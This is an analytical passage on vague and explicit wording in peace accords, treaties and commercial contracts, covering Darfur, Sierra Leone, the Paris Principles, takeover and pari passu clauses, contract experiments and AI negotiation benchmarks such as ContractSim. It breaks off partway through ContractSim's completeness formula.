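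The African Union mediator Sam Ibok added a sentence by hand at the Chadian mediators' request: "The forces of the armed opposition should be assembled in clearly identified sites." He stamped the change, and the government signed. Ibok later said he had expected somebody to take the new version back to the rebels for approval, but nobody did.

The government then read the two sentences together and argued that it had to neutralise the militias only if the rebels assembled. The rebels would hardly have agreed to that condition, since assembling would have made them easy targets. They refused to attend any further talks mediated by Chad. The agreement also had no maps, so the observers could not check where each side's forces were supposed to be. Both sides broke the ceasefire in the following months.

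An AI mediator could easily provide a shared draft with a visible record of changes. This would have prevented the confusion over the text, but it would not have resolved the underlying disagreement about who should give up military protection first. Nathan and Duursma also report that both sides signed for reasons other than preparing for serious talks. The rebels wanted time to move the fighting elsewhere, and the government expected the ceasefire to confine the rebels to mountains and desert.

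The next major agreement for Darfur shows that length and detail cannot make up for this. In April 2006 the mediators gave the parties an 86-page English draft covering security, politics and the economy, with five days to accept it. The draft contained many terms that the parties had never negotiated. The rebels asked for three more weeks but got only two short extensions. The government and one rebel faction then signed. The other factions refused, and the war continued.

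Although the 2004 ceasefire failed, the Security Council used it to hold the parties accountable for continued violence, and it opened the way for African Union observers and troops.

### The Abidjan accord

In November 1996 the government of Sierra Leone and a rebel group, the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), signed a peace accord in Abidjan. It collapsed within months. For *Ambiguous Provisions of Peace Agreements*, Foday-Musa interviewed 40 people who had taken part in the process or knew it well. More than 85 per cent described key parts of the accord as vague. They recalled that the government expected the RUF to disarm before political reform, while the RUF expected reform first. They also recalled a dispute over the amnesty, which the RUF thought covered its fighters unconditionally and the government thought covered only those who disarmed.

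Some of these recollections do not match the document. Foday-Musa reports that the accord had no timetable or outside mechanism for disarmament, and that it neither named the foreign forces that had to leave nor gave a date. Yet the text in The Sierra Leone Web's *Peace Agreement between the Government of the Republic of Sierra Leone* contains all of these:

| Subject | What the accord provides |
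|---|---|
| Disarmament | RUF fighters start moving into camps within one month and finish within three, and disarm on arrival |
| Monitoring | Both parties ask for a neutral international group to monitor breaches |
| Foreign forces | Executive Outcomes, a private military company, leaves five weeks after the monitors deploy |
| Amnesty | No prosecution of RUF members for acts before the signing, with no condition that they disarm |

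The interviews took place in 2023, more than 26 years after the signing. By then the participants knew that nobody had carried out the timetable, and they may have remembered this as a flaw in the wording. Similarly, the amnesty text supports neither the government's condition nor the belief of some RUF members that the amnesty would also cover their later acts. Explicit terms can still produce rival readings when each side wants a different deal.

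The accord did leave an important gap. It required both sides to request monitors but did not settle how many. The plan was for 700, the RUF would accept only 120, and they never agreed. As a result, the five-week countdown for Executive Outcomes never began, which shows that an exact deadline is of little use if one side can block the event that starts it.

The *Detailed Implementation Timeline* in the University of Notre Dame's Peace Accords Matrix database records that no camps opened and the monitoring group never formed. Executive Outcomes left anyway in February 1997, without the supervision the accord required. By then the government and an allied militia had attacked RUF units, and in May soldiers allied with the RUF overthrew the government. Foday-Musa accepts that vague wording was not the only cause, and also cites weak state institutions, a lack of credible security guarantees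 and the RUF's wish to keep its weapons and territory.

### A test of firm and weak wording

Cases like these cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the issue's difficulty. Negotiators usually save their loosest language for the demands that governments least want to meet, so if governments ignore a loosely worded demand, the reason could be the wording or the demand itself.

Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, found an agreement that largely avoids this problem. The Paris Principles set out how a country should design a national human rights institution, such as a commission that investigates abuses. A handful of practitioners wrote them in a couple of days in 1991, with very limited information. The UN General Assembly adopted the text unchanged in 1993 as a non-binding standard, so governments had almost no chance to weaken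 the parts they disliked.

The text still mixes firm and weak wording. For example, an institution "shall" have as broad a mandate as possible but "may" have the power to hear complaints. Linos and Pegram, with a team of law students, recorded whether institutions in 107 countries had adopted each of 22 such provisions. They compared institutions founded before and after the Principles, and used statistical models to account for other differences between them.

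In their summary for Good Authority, a political science site, Linos and Pegram report that firm wording raised the probability of a country adopting a provision from 55 to 74 per cent. For weakly worded provisions, the probability stayed the same or fell. One firmly worded provision gives the institution a mandate to advise on legislation. Among institutions founded before the Principles, 63 per cent had this mandate, compared with 79 per cent of those founded afterwards.

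The fall is the more surprising result, since one might expect even a weak recommendation to help a little. Both democracies and authoritarian states followed the firm terms closely, but authoritarian states ignored the weak ones or reduced their efforts. A government can use a weak term as an excuse. When Chile created an institution that could not hear individual complaints, the responsible minister said the Paris Principles did not make this power indispensable.

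The study is strong evidence about firmness but weaker evidence about vagueness. "As broad a mandate as possible" is a vague phrase attached to a firm "shall", while "may hear complaints" describes a clear power that a country is free to leave out. A drafter can therefore leave the content of a duty open without making the duty optional. The drafters also did not choose between "shall" and "may" at random, and may have reserved "shall" for powers that governments would come to see as essential anyway.

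Despite these results, a weak provision that achieves nothing by itself can still be worthwhile if insisting on firm wording would put the rest of the agreement at risk. Suppose 100 countries are negotiating a text with ten firm provisions, each of which will lead 19 more countries to adopt it, for a total of 190 extra adoptions. Making an eleventh, disputed provision firm would add 19 more, but it might make the whole negotiation fail. If all adoptions are equally valuable, the firm version is better only if the added risk of failure is below about 9 per cent, because 19 is about 9 per cent of 209.

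Negotiators still use this kind of wording. Linos and Pegram note that under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, states are to plan for adaptation "as appropriate", and fear that governments will concentrate on the firmer duties to cut emissions. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026 includes a promise of outside testing "where appropriate". A company that wants outside testing will probably arrange it, but one that doesn't can call it inappropriate unless somebody else has the authority to decide.

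### Flexibility in civil-war ceasefires

Parties can also sign an incomplete agreement and schedule talks to finish it. Park (2023), in *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war cease-fire agreements?*, tested whether such arrangements help ceasefires last. The study covers 50 ceasefires written in English between 1989 and 2008. Each one receives a flexibility score from 0 to 5, with a point for each of these features:

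- a clause allowing amendments on a specific issue
- a clause allowing amendments to the whole agreement
- planned talks on details of the current agreement
- planned talks on new issues
- no statement that the agreement is binding

Park then used news reports to find the first confirmed fighting by a signatory, and estimated the hazard, which is the risk that a ceasefire that has held so far will break on a given day. Each additional point raised the hazard by 32 per cent when time was counted from signing, and by 46 per cent when it was counted from the date the ceasefire took effect. The statistical evidence for the second figure is much stronger.

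Suppose a ceasefire has a 10 per cent chance of breaking in its first month. Under the higher of the two estimates, the chance would be about 14 per cent with one additional flexible feature and about 28 per cent with three.

Park suggests that the prospect of future talks gives each side a reason to fight for a better position before those talks begin. This problem is worse in civil wars, because a group that has disarmed may not survive a single betrayal. Much of the case for flexible agreements comes from situations like trade, where partners who expect to deal with each other for years can tolerate an occasional violation.

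These features are separate from vague wording. A ceasefire could define every front line exactly and still score five, and one full of words like "reasonable" could score zero. The results are more relevant to an AI mediator that proposes that the parties sign now and settle the remaining issues later. Such a plan can still work. El Salvador's government and rebels scheduled a meeting for a fixed date in January 1992 to negotiate the timetable and the dismantling of the rebel army, and that peace process ended the war.

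Park warns against treating the relationship as causal. Negotiators may add flexible features when they already doubt that the ceasefire will last. The study controls for several possible causes, including whether the parties signed during the war or after the fighting ended, but it cannot measure how sincere they were.

### What the surviving agreements leave out

The tendency of hard issues to attract loose wording can make vagueness look harmful even when it has no effect. Imagine 50 easy issues, of which 20 per cent lead to a breakdown however the parties word them, and 50 hard issues, of which 60 per cent do. Negotiators use vague terms for 10 of the easy issues and 40 of the hard ones:

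| Wording | Easy issues | Hard issues | Expected breakdowns | Breakdown rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 10 | 40 | 2 + 24 = 26 | 52% |
| Explicit | 40 | 10 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 28% |

The vague terms fail almost twice as often, although the wording affects none of the outcomes. Linos and Pegram's study is valuable because the Paris Principles weaken this link between difficulty and wording, which the five cases above do not remove.

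Studies of signed agreements also miss failed negotiations, which rarely produce a text. Suppose mediators insist on explicit terms in 100 conflicts, 40 pairs of enemies sign, and 30 of those agreements hold. If the mediators had allowed vague terms, 90 pairs might have signed and 45 agreements might have held. A study of signed agreements would find a success rate of 75 per cent for explicit terms and 50 per cent for vague ones, even though vague terms would have produced 15 more lasting agreements. Demanding precision may also reduce how many states join a multilateral treaty.

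The General Assembly's rejection of draft resolutions in July 1967 is evidence that a clear demand for full withdrawal could not pass there, but it does not show what the Security Council would have accepted under more pressure. If an AI mediator kept a confidential record of which wordings each side rejected and why, later researchers would have much better evidence.

Well-known cases probably make vagueness look more dangerous than it is. People write about unclear clauses that cause disputes, but rarely about those that officials quietly settle at a yearly meeting.

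### Agreements that leave room for disagreement

Some disagreements, unlike those in the examples so far, may never need to be resolved, and an agreement can properly leave them alone. Caradon's position on Resolution 242 was close to this. He held that each government could keep its own view as long as they all supported the same peace envoy and text.

The Good Friday Agreement's treatment of Northern Ireland's status is a better example. Unionists want to remain in the United Kingdom and nationalists want a united Ireland. The agreement requires neither side to give up its aim, and it makes any change of status depend on the consent of a majority in Northern Ireland. It leaves the final outcome open but sets explicit terms for deciding it, so people who disagree about the future can still govern together.

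This defence works best for disagreements about principle or the distant future, and is much weaker when the disputed term decides what someone must do next week. Two governments can disagree for decades about who rightfully owns a river, but the dam's operator has to know how much water to release on Monday. In Darfur and Sierra Leone, the parties disagreed about who would give up protection first, and neither side could safely wait for an answer.

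The Gaza plan that the Security Council endorsed in Resolution 2803, in November 2025, promises very little on statehood. It says that once the Palestinian Authority has reformed and rebuilding has advanced, the conditions "may finally be in place" for a path to a Palestinian state. That wording let governments with opposite views on statehood support the same text. Israeli forces are to withdraw according to "standards, milestones, and timeframes linked to demilitarization", which are left to be agreed by the Israeli military, an international force, the guarantors of the ceasefire and the United States.

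This is clearer than Resolution 242 about who should settle the details left open. However, Hamas has no say in setting milestones that depend on its own disarmament, and Israel holds territory until the others agree on them. The withdrawal clause carries the same risk as the Abidjan accord's clause on Executive Outcomes, because one side can block the next step by not taking the step before it.

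### What separates the cases that held

In nearly every case, delay helped one side more than the other. The cases differed in what that side would lose by using the open term to delay indefinitely.

| Open term | Who gained from delay | What that side still wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from Sinai | Israel, which held the land | Peace with Egypt | Full withdrawal in 1982 |
| Start of IRA disarmament | The IRA, which kept its weapons | A place in government for Sinn Féin | Complete in 2005, five years late |
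| Water in a drought | Israel, which controlled deliveries | Continued peace with Jordan | Settled within the treaty |
| Militias and rebel forces in Darfur | Each side, at different times | Little, since both expected to gain by fighting | Violations within months |
| Size of the Abidjan monitoring group | Whoever preferred to keep fighting | Little that the accord could deliver | War within two months |

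An open term is therefore safer if the side that benefits from delay will lose something valuable by refusing to settle it. A mediator can sometimes arrange this by tying a later benefit, such as money or a seat in government, to progress on the open term. This works only if that side cares about the benefit and the mediator can withhold it.

The parties also need to know that the term is open, and to have the same text. They do not have to agree on its meaning. In 1967 the delegates stated their different readings in public. The Darfur rebels never had the chance to accept or reject the sentence that the government later used against them.

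A body that will interpret the term or verify compliance should be ready to work when the agreement takes effect. The commission in Northern Ireland already existed when the parties signed. In Sierra Leone, the parties left the size of the monitoring group to be decided later, and then disagreed about that too. The agreement should have specified the group's size, funding and powers.

Steps that leave one side exposed, such as handing over weapons, leaving a defensive position or opening a border, need the most precise wording. If the parties cannot agree on the order, they can divide the step into smaller ones that both sides take at the same time, so that neither loses everything if the other cheats. Water deliveries need less precision, because a country that receives too little one year can receive more the next.

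Five cases are too few to show how much each of these conditions matters, and some of the conditions tend to occur together. For example, parties who want peace are also more likely to set up a working commission and to read the final text carefully. A mediator who finds that one side expects to win by fighting should not assume that better or vaguer wording will change that side's mind.

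## What commercial contracts and experiments show

When a court rules on an unclear term in a business contract, later parties learn how judges will read it and can keep or change the wording. Takeover lawyers have kept one vague clause through decades of litigation, apparently because it suits them. Governments that borrow abroad kept another mainly because earlier contracts contained it, and in Argentina's case it led to a default.

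### The buyer's way out of a takeover

Most large takeover contracts contain a "material adverse change" clause, which lets the buyer withdraw if the company's condition becomes much worse before the sale closes. Choi and Triantis cite an American Bar Association study in which 97 per cent of the agreements gave the buyer this right.

When the drug company Pfizer agreed to buy its rival Wyeth in 2009, their contract covered anything materially adverse to Wyeth's finances, business or operations, without giving a figure for "materially". The lawyers did set figures for other terms. The contract barred Wyeth from paying more than $50 million for any other business before the sale closed, and from hiring anyone at a base salary of $215,000 or more.

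Most of these clauses exclude certain causes, such as a recession, a slump in the industry, a new law or a war, unless the company suffers disproportionately. The buyer therefore bears risks that the seller can neither control nor foresee better than anyone else. The seller bears the remaining risks, mostly problems specific to the company that the seller may have known about or could have prevented.

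Delaware's courts have decided the leading cases. In 2001 Tyson Foods tried to abandon its purchase of IBP, a meat producer whose quarterly earnings had fallen by 64 per cent from a year earlier. The judge ordered Tyson to complete the purchase. According to Weil's *A Delaware Case Has Finally Determined That There is Such a Thing*, the judge read the clause as protection against unknown events that threaten a company's earnings for a long time, so a "short-term hiccup" was not enough to let Tyson withdraw.

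A Delaware court first released a buyer under such a clause in 2018. In April 2017 the German company Fresenius had agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs. Mintz's *Delaware Court Finds “Material Adverse Effect” Allows Buyer to Terminate Merger Agreement* (2018) values the deal at $4.75 billion. Akorn's performance then "fell off a cliff", a phrase quoted in Richards, Layton & Finger's *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018), largely because of new competition that hurt Akorn much more than its rivals. By the time of the trial, the decline had lasted a full year and showed no sign of ending. The court also found serious problems with the data Akorn had given to regulators, and it let Fresenius withdraw.

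The standard for proving a material adverse effect remained high. In 2020 the investment firm Kohlberg tried to escape a $550 million purchase of DecoPac, a supplier of cake decorations, by arguing that the COVID-19 pandemic had caused one. DecoPac's sales had dropped sharply but soon began to recover, and in 2021 the court ordered Kohlberg to buy the company.

These rulings have made the clause clearer than its wording alone. Lawyers now know that the decline must be large, long-lasting and mostly specific to the company, although nobody can say exactly how large or how long. Parties to an unusual agreement, such as two states that write "equitably" in a treaty no tribunal has interpreted, have no comparable cases to guide them.

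### Why deal lawyers keep the clause vague

After the attacks of September 2001 and again after the 2008 financial crisis, commentators expected takeover contracts to start including numerical thresholds. A few did, such as the agreement to buy Goodman Global, which required the company to earn at least $255 million in 2007 before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. But Choi and Triantis found little sign of a general change.

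They consider several explanations for why these deals lack a precise earnings threshold. Saving drafting time is a weak one, because a threshold takes one line to write and the deals are worth billions. The advisers' incentives are a more plausible explanation. Investment bankers may be paid only if the parties sign, and a lawyer who departs from the usual wording takes a risk but gets little credit for preventing a lawsuit years later. A seller might also avoid asking for a precise threshold because the request would hint at trouble. But the same sellers openly negotiate what the buyer must pay if the deal collapses, so they are evidently willing to discuss failure.

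Another explanation for the vague wording is that it gives buyers bargaining power. In 2007 the investment firm Lone Star agreed to pay $15.10 a share for the lender Accredited Home Lenders. It invoked the material adverse effect clause after Accredited disclosed that it might not survive, and the two sides settled on $11.75. Slack and Glasser (2018), in *The Material Adverse Effect Landscape after Akorn v. Fresenius*, expected the Akorn ruling to give buyers more leverage of this kind. But that leverage weakens the seller's position, so it does not explain why both sides would agree to the wording.

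Choi and Triantis's own explanation, introduced earlier, is that the expense of a lawsuit deters sellers with bad cases. The range of legal costs that deters only those sellers can be narrow. Suppose the contract price is 80, the company is worth 60 to the seller if it is sound and 50 if it is damaged, and the buyer refuses to close. A seller who wins in court gets the price and hands over the company, so winning is worth 20 if the company is sound and 30 if it is damaged. If the seller wins 70 per cent of the time with a sound company and 30 per cent with a damaged one, a lawsuit brings in 14 on average for a sound company and 9 for a damaged one, before costs. Legal costs would therefore have to fall between 9 and 14 to deter only the seller of a damaged company.

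| Seller's cost of suing | Sound company | Damaged company | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Sues | Sues | The buyer may have to take a damaged company |
| 12 | Sues | Does not sue | The buyer escapes only when it should |
| 16 | Does not sue | Does not sue | The buyer can abandon any deal |

If AI tools cut the cost of this lawsuit from 12 to 6, the clause would no longer separate good cases from bad ones. Choi and Triantis argue more generally that more accurate courts are not necessarily an improvement if litigation also becomes cheaper. The parties can compensate by changing the stakes, for instance with a fixed fee for withdrawing, or by changing the procedure.

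It is hard to tell whether the clause works this way. If only sellers of sound companies sue, sellers should win most of their cases, as they did in Delaware. But sellers would also win if judges disliked releasing buyers, and then the owners of damaged companies would have little reason not to sue. Akorn itself sued to enforce its deal even though its business had collapsed. Many disputes also end in private settlements, and a researcher who sees only the new price cannot tell whether the company was sound.

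Thomas (2023), in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, gives lawyers a more practical test. Thomas first asks whether a vague term would give "you" a material strategic advantage and, if so, advises using one. If not, Thomas then asks about revealing bad news, errors in the precise wording and the cost of negotiating it. That order makes sense for an AI negotiator working for one side, but an AI mediator could not adopt it because an advantage for one party may be a loss for the other.

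### A clause that almost nobody understood

"Pari passu" is Latin for "on an equal footing". Government bonds have contained pari passu clauses for more than a century. The version in the bonds Argentina began issuing in 1994 had two sentences. One said the bonds would rank equally among themselves. The other said Argentina's "payment obligations" under them would rank at least equally with its other unsecured foreign debt.

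When a company goes bankrupt, rank determines which creditors are paid first. But a country cannot go bankrupt, so it is unclear what a clause promising equal rank gives its creditors. The clause might only forbid the government to make other bonds legally senior, or it might forbid the government to pay other bondholders but not these. It is therefore ambiguous in the sense used here, although few signatories of such contracts seem to have had either reading in mind.

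The difference became important after Argentina defaulted in 2001. In 2005 it offered creditors new bonds worth 25 to 29 cents for each dollar of the old ones, and it made a similar offer in 2010. Creditors holding over 91 per cent of the debt accepted. Some of those who refused, known as holdouts, were hedge funds that had bought the old bonds from other investors, in some cases as late as June 2010. Argentina paid the new bonds on time but paid nothing on the old ones. It also passed the "Lock Law", which barred any settlement with the holdouts.

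The holdouts sued in New York under the pari passu clause. Argentina argued that everyone in the market had understood for 50 years that the clause concerned only legal rank. The Second Circuit rejected this in *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina* (2012), partly because Argentina's own brief contained the remark that "no one knows what the clause really means". The judges reasoned that the clause's two sentences must have different meanings. If the first prevented Argentina from issuing senior debt, the second, about payment obligations, must prevent it from paying other bonds while it refused to pay these.

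The remedy was more damaging than the interpretation. The court ordered Argentina, whenever it paid the new bondholders, to pay the holdouts the same fraction of what they were owed, and warned banks not to help it disobey. At first even the appeal judges could not tell what "the same fraction" meant. Suppose Argentina paid in full $100,000 of interest due on the new bonds. If the fraction was measured against the interest due, Argentina might owe the holdouts 100 per cent of their claims, or about $1.33 billion. If it was measured against everything outstanding on the new bonds, and $100,000 was 1 per cent of that, Argentina might owe them only 1 per cent, or about $13 million.

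The trial judge chose the harsher formula, and the appeals court upheld it in August 2013, as Morgan Lewis' *Second Circuit Rules Against Argentina, Grants Stay for Certiorari Petition* reported. Argentina would not pay on those terms, and in July 2014 it defaulted on the new bonds although it had the money to pay the interest. It settled with the main holdouts in 2016.

The judges later limited the ruling's effect on other countries. The 2013 ruling concerned only this clause and Argentina's extraordinary conduct. In a later case, described in Clifford Chance's *Sovereign Pari Passu Clauses* (2017), the same trial judge held that paying some creditors and not others did not by itself breach the clause, and emphasised the Lock Law instead. The clause had looked harmless for decades, and bondholders could not have predicted from its text either the drastic first reading or the narrower later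 one.

### Telling a chosen clause from a copied one

Both clauses are unclear and appear in contracts worth billions, but the people who use them treat them very differently. In *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, Gulati and Scott drew on more than two hundred interviews to find out why pari passu clauses had survived. According to a review in Jotwell, most of the practitioners who drafted the contracts could not coherently explain the clause's origin, purpose or meaning. The lawyers left the clause alone even after a Belgian court ruled for a holdout creditor of Peru in 2000.

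Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *Variation in Boilerplate*, tested whether differences in the wording of the pari passu clause were deliberate. They collected 691 government bond offerings under foreign law by 90 issuers, from June 2011 to December 2016. The clause came in four versions, which carried different risks of a lawsuit like the one against Argentina. If each government had chosen a version to suit its needs, most should have kept theirs after the ruling against Argentina. Only those with Argentina's version, in which the bonds rank equally "in right of payment", should have changed the wording, and only enough to restore the meaning they had wanted. If the differences were accidents of copying, all governments should have moved towards a single version.

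| Version of the clause | Share of offerings in 2011 | Share in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds rank equally | 22.6% | 69.4% |
| Bonds rank equally in right of payment | 30.2% | 8.3% |
| Any version, subject to the borrower's mandatory law | 47.2% | 21.5% |

The remaining version, which expressly promises equal payment, was always rare. The most revealing change is the decline of the "mandatory law" exception, shown in the last row of the table. This exception gave governments the best protection because they could defeat holdouts by changing their own law. In 12 cases, governments dropped it anyway and accepted a greater risk.

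This is good evidence that few governments had chosen their wording with care, but it isn't conclusive. Most of the change came after October 2014, when officials and lawyers met to agree on a standard version, which the International Monetary Fund was promoting. A government that once preferred its old wording might have given it up to match the market. Two of the study's researchers also organised one of the meetings, although they had meant only to study why nothing was changing.

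Choi et al. (2017), in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate*, note that borrowers issued trillions of dollars in bonds with the uncorrected clause before serious revisions began in late 2014. Governments had a reason to delay, since clarifying the clause in new bonds might lead a court to infer that their old bonds meant something else. An AI drafting tool could create the same problem by clarifying a standard term in one contract while hundreds of the client's older contracts still contain the original wording.

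Takeover clauses show more signs of deliberate choice. Lawyers negotiate them heavily, broaden or narrow the exclusions depending on whether the market favours buyers or sellers, and adapt them to the company being bought. For example, the agreement to buy the student lender Sallie Mae excluded new laws on student loans unless they were worse for the company than proposals already public. After the IBP ruling, exclusions for general economic conditions became more common, as one would expect if lawyers were responding to the decision.

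Even so, parts of a takeover clause can be copied. *Contract Production in M&A Markets* (Choi, Gulati and colleagues, 2023) contrasts bond markets, where everyone uses the standard form despite its known drawbacks, with private company sales, where parties weigh standard terms against tailored ones. The same contract can contain an exclusion that took a week to negotiate and a phrase that nobody discussed.

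The best test is therefore to look for evidence that someone chose the vague term deliberately. Anyone who did should be able to name the clearer wording they rejected and explain what they would have lost by accepting it. Drafts and emails from the negotiation can confirm this. Without such evidence, an interpreter should be wary of giving weight to small differences from the standard wording. The New York judges assumed that a second sentence must have been added for a reason, but that assumption is much less sensible when the parties inherited the sentence than when they wrote it themselves.

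### Experiments on fixed and flexible prices

Real contracts differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of one open term, so researchers have turned to laboratory experiments. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) tested the theory, described earlier, that people who feel short-changed keep to the letter of a contract but withhold goodwill, which economists call "shading".

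Students in Zurich traded as buyers and sellers over a series of rounds. They signed each contract before they knew the seller's cost, which would be 20 four times out of five and 80 otherwise. Sellers competed for each contract in an auction. Under a rigid contract, the auction fixed the price, which could not exceed 75, so no trade took place if the cost was 80. Under a flexible contract, the auction set only a minimum price, and the buyer chose the final price after learning the cost. The seller then supplied either normal quality, worth 140 to the buyer, or low quality, worth 100.

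Erlei and Reinhold point out in *To Choose or Not to Choose* that supplying low quality raised the seller's costs, so a seller interested only in money would never do it. Sellers with a rigid contract supplied low quality in about 6 per cent of trades. With a flexible contract, they did so in about 25 per cent of trades when the cost was low and 30 per cent when it was high.

This was enough to cancel the benefit of flexibility. Low quality cost the buyer 40 and the seller 5, and when the two did not trade, each received 10. The expected joint gain per contract works out roughly as follows:

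| | Rigid price | Flexible price |
|---|---|---|
| If quality were always normal | 100 | 108 |
| Loss from low quality | 2 | 12 |
| Joint gain | 98 | 96 |

The flexible contract should have been better because it allowed trade even when the cost was 80. But some sellers were angry enough to pay for revenge when a buyer who could have paid 140 offered 50. The same price caused much less resentment when the auction had fixed it, presumably because the buyer had not picked it.

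Erlei and Reinhold note that when Fehr and colleagues narrowed the range of possible price increases, sellers supplied low quality less often. This suggests that if the river states cannot fix the drought cut in advance, they could agree to keep it between 15 and 25 per cent. The narrow range would make either government less likely to feel cheated.

In later experiments, reported in *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2011), Fehr, Hart and Zehnder let traders add informal agreements and renegotiate afterwards. The basic pattern held, but having these options changed how people judged the outcome, even when they did not use them.

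Conversation made a larger difference. Brandts, Charness and Ellman (2016), in *Let's Talk*, compared rigid and flexible contracts with and without free discussion between buyer and seller. Without discussion, rigid contracts were more common and earned both sides more, much as Fehr and colleagues would have predicted. When buyer and seller could write freely to each other, flexible contracts became much more common and earned more. A buyer who can explain a price, or promise a fair one beforehand, can apparently prevent much of the resentment. AI negotiators that exchange only numbers would remove the discussion that made flexible contracts work.

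### Experiments on enforcement and detail

Two other studies seem to favour looser contracts. In *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust*, Malhotra and Murnighan (2002) ran two laboratory experiments in which people decided whether to trust a partner under a binding or a non-binding contract. Binding contracts produced cooperation, but people attributed it to the contract rather than to their partner's character. When the researchers removed the contracts, trust fell sharply among those who had relied on binding ones. Non-binding contracts were a weaker safeguard at the start, but people who saw a partner cooperate under one credited the partner.

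Chou, Halevy and colleagues (2017), in *The Goldilocks Contract*, instead varied how specific contracts were. Across nine field and laboratory experiments, people who received less specific contracts persisted longer at tasks, were more creative and cooperated more. The researchers attributed this to a greater sense of autonomy, which made the work more rewarding in itself. The benefit appeared only if the contract still gave people enough structure. It came from less specific wording in clauses that control behaviour, such as legal conditions, but not in technical clauses that people need to coordinate their work.

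These results conflict with those of Fehr and colleagues only if "flexible", "non-binding" and "less specific" mean the same thing. Fehr and colleagues left the price open, so every unit the buyer kept came out of the seller's earnings. In the experiments by Chou and colleagues, looser wording gave a worker more freedom without giving another person the power to take money away. Malhotra and Murnighan varied whether anyone could enforce the contract, which doesn't depend on how detailed it is, since an explicit promise to deliver 400 boxes at noon on Friday can still be unenforceable.

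The findings suggest that the river treaty should be more precise about some terms than others. The drought cut resembles a price, because more water for one state means less for the other, so the states should fix it or keep it within a narrow range. How each state achieves its cut is more like a worker's method. If the treaty dictates crops and irrigation schedules, farmers and officials may do only what it requires. The treaty should specify the format of the flow data exactly, because that is a technical matter.

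This extrapolates from small stakes. Students who lose a few francs' worth of profit to an unfair price may be more willing to punish than a company whose managers answer to shareholders, or less willing than a government whose farmers have lost a harvest. The trust experiments are also of limited use to parties who cannot risk a first betrayal. A ceasefire may need binding terms even if each side then attributes the other's restraint to the monitors.

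### Firm terms with guiding principles

Some contracts try to combine the benefits of vague and explicit terms. Frydlinger and Hart (2019), in *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness*, propose that the parties fix prices and duties where they can and agree on principles for situations the contract does not cover. These principles include loyalty (giving the other side's interests the same weight as one's own) and equity (sharing gains and burdens in proportion to what each side contributes and risks).

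The idea rests on the theory that Fehr and colleagues tested. In the earlier nanny example, the two sides expected $240 and $120, so a compromise of $180 left each feeling short-changed by $60. If a principle they had discussed beforehand narrowed those expectations to $200 and $160, the same compromise would leave each side feeling short-changed by only $20, and on the same assumptions their joint loss would fall from $60 to $20.

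So the principles can be useful even if a court never enforces them, but only if they narrow the parties' expectations. A word like "equity" copied from a template will not do that. If each river state privately takes equity to mean its own drought formula, the original dispute remains. The parties need to work through a few cases together, such as a dry year just after one state has paid for a new reservoir, and write down how the principle would apply.

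The field evidence is encouraging but thin. *A New Approach to Contracts* (2019), by Frydlinger, Hart and the supply-chain researcher Kate Vitasek, describes how Dell and FedEx rewrote a contract for handling returned computers after years of friction. Over the next two years, the companies cut costs by 42 per cent and scrap by 67 per cent. The article also describes how a health authority on Vancouver Island used the method to repair its relationship with a group of hospital doctors.

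Proponents of the method selected these cases, and neither has a comparison group. Dell and FedEx also changed their incentives and the way they managed the work, so it isn't clear how much the principles contributed. Both relationships had become bad enough that almost any serious renegotiation might have helped. A better test would take many similar contracts, keep the prices and duties the same, and add principles the parties have discussed to a random half. AI negotiation platforms that handle thousands of routine supply contracts could run such a trial if they recorded later disputes and work quality as well as whether the parties signed.

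## What AI agents write, leave out and honour when they negotiate

People made every choice in the experiments described above. As AI agents take over some of these choices, the value of an open term will depend on what the agents write, what they leave out and whether they keep to the agreement.

The agents already bargain well. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used exercises from an MBA course and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 matched or outperformed students who had just finished a semester of negotiation training. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) had 13 models haggle with a simulated buyer or seller. The best models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the gain they captured. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, ran about 120,000 negotiations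 between agents that followed instructions written by competition entrants. MIT Sloan later put the total at over 180,000. Friendlier agents reached more deals but got less out of each one. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports a similar contest among five leading models, but Yale's announcement did not name the winner.

These tests show little about how agents use open terms because they leave almost no room for them. Zhang and colleagues' agents settled a single price, and the MIT agents bargained over the price of a chair or a fixed list of issues. In PieArena, both sides submit the final deal as structured data, and a deal that the software cannot verify counts as no deal, so two agents could not agree to "a reasonable bonus". One PieArena scenario includes payments that depend on a later approval, but that is an explicit contingency clause.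 The tests also end once the agents reach a deal, so they cannot show whether an agent would have kept its promises.

### The catering game

ContractSim, a test suite that Sajja and Zimmermann built with two colleagues, tests how models negotiate a contract and what they do afterwards. One model plays a customer with $200 who wants regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup, and another plays the caterer. They have up to 50 rounds to agree on a contract in ordinary English. The contract then runs for eleven weeks. The customer pays in the odd weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers in the even weeks. After signing, the two sides cannot talk or renegotiate, and nobody enforces the contract.

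The researchers varied how much could go wrong. In the most uncertain version, ingredient prices change from one delivery to the next, between half and all of each order arrives, and stored food spoils. Only the caterer sees this. Suppose the customer wants one of each dish and values them at $21 in total. The caterer needs two units each of mozzarella, basil and tomato. If its store is empty, it has to order four of each to be certain of receiving two, which costs $24 at average prices. Leftovers can make later weeks cheaper, but a firm promise to deliver is expensive, so both sides could gain from a clause that allows for an occasional shortfall.

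### How ContractSim measures completeness

ContractSim models a contract as a constraint on joint behaviour and allows a 5 per cent chance of violation. In the catering game, the constraint consists of prices, delivery and payment schedules, and any contingency clauses. A language model that takes no part in the negotiation translates the English text into this form.

ContractSim's completeness score does not count under-specification. It reflects only the risk that the parties will be unable to meet the terms:

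completeness = 1 − [(1 − S₁) + (1 − S₂) + … + (1 − S₅)] / 5

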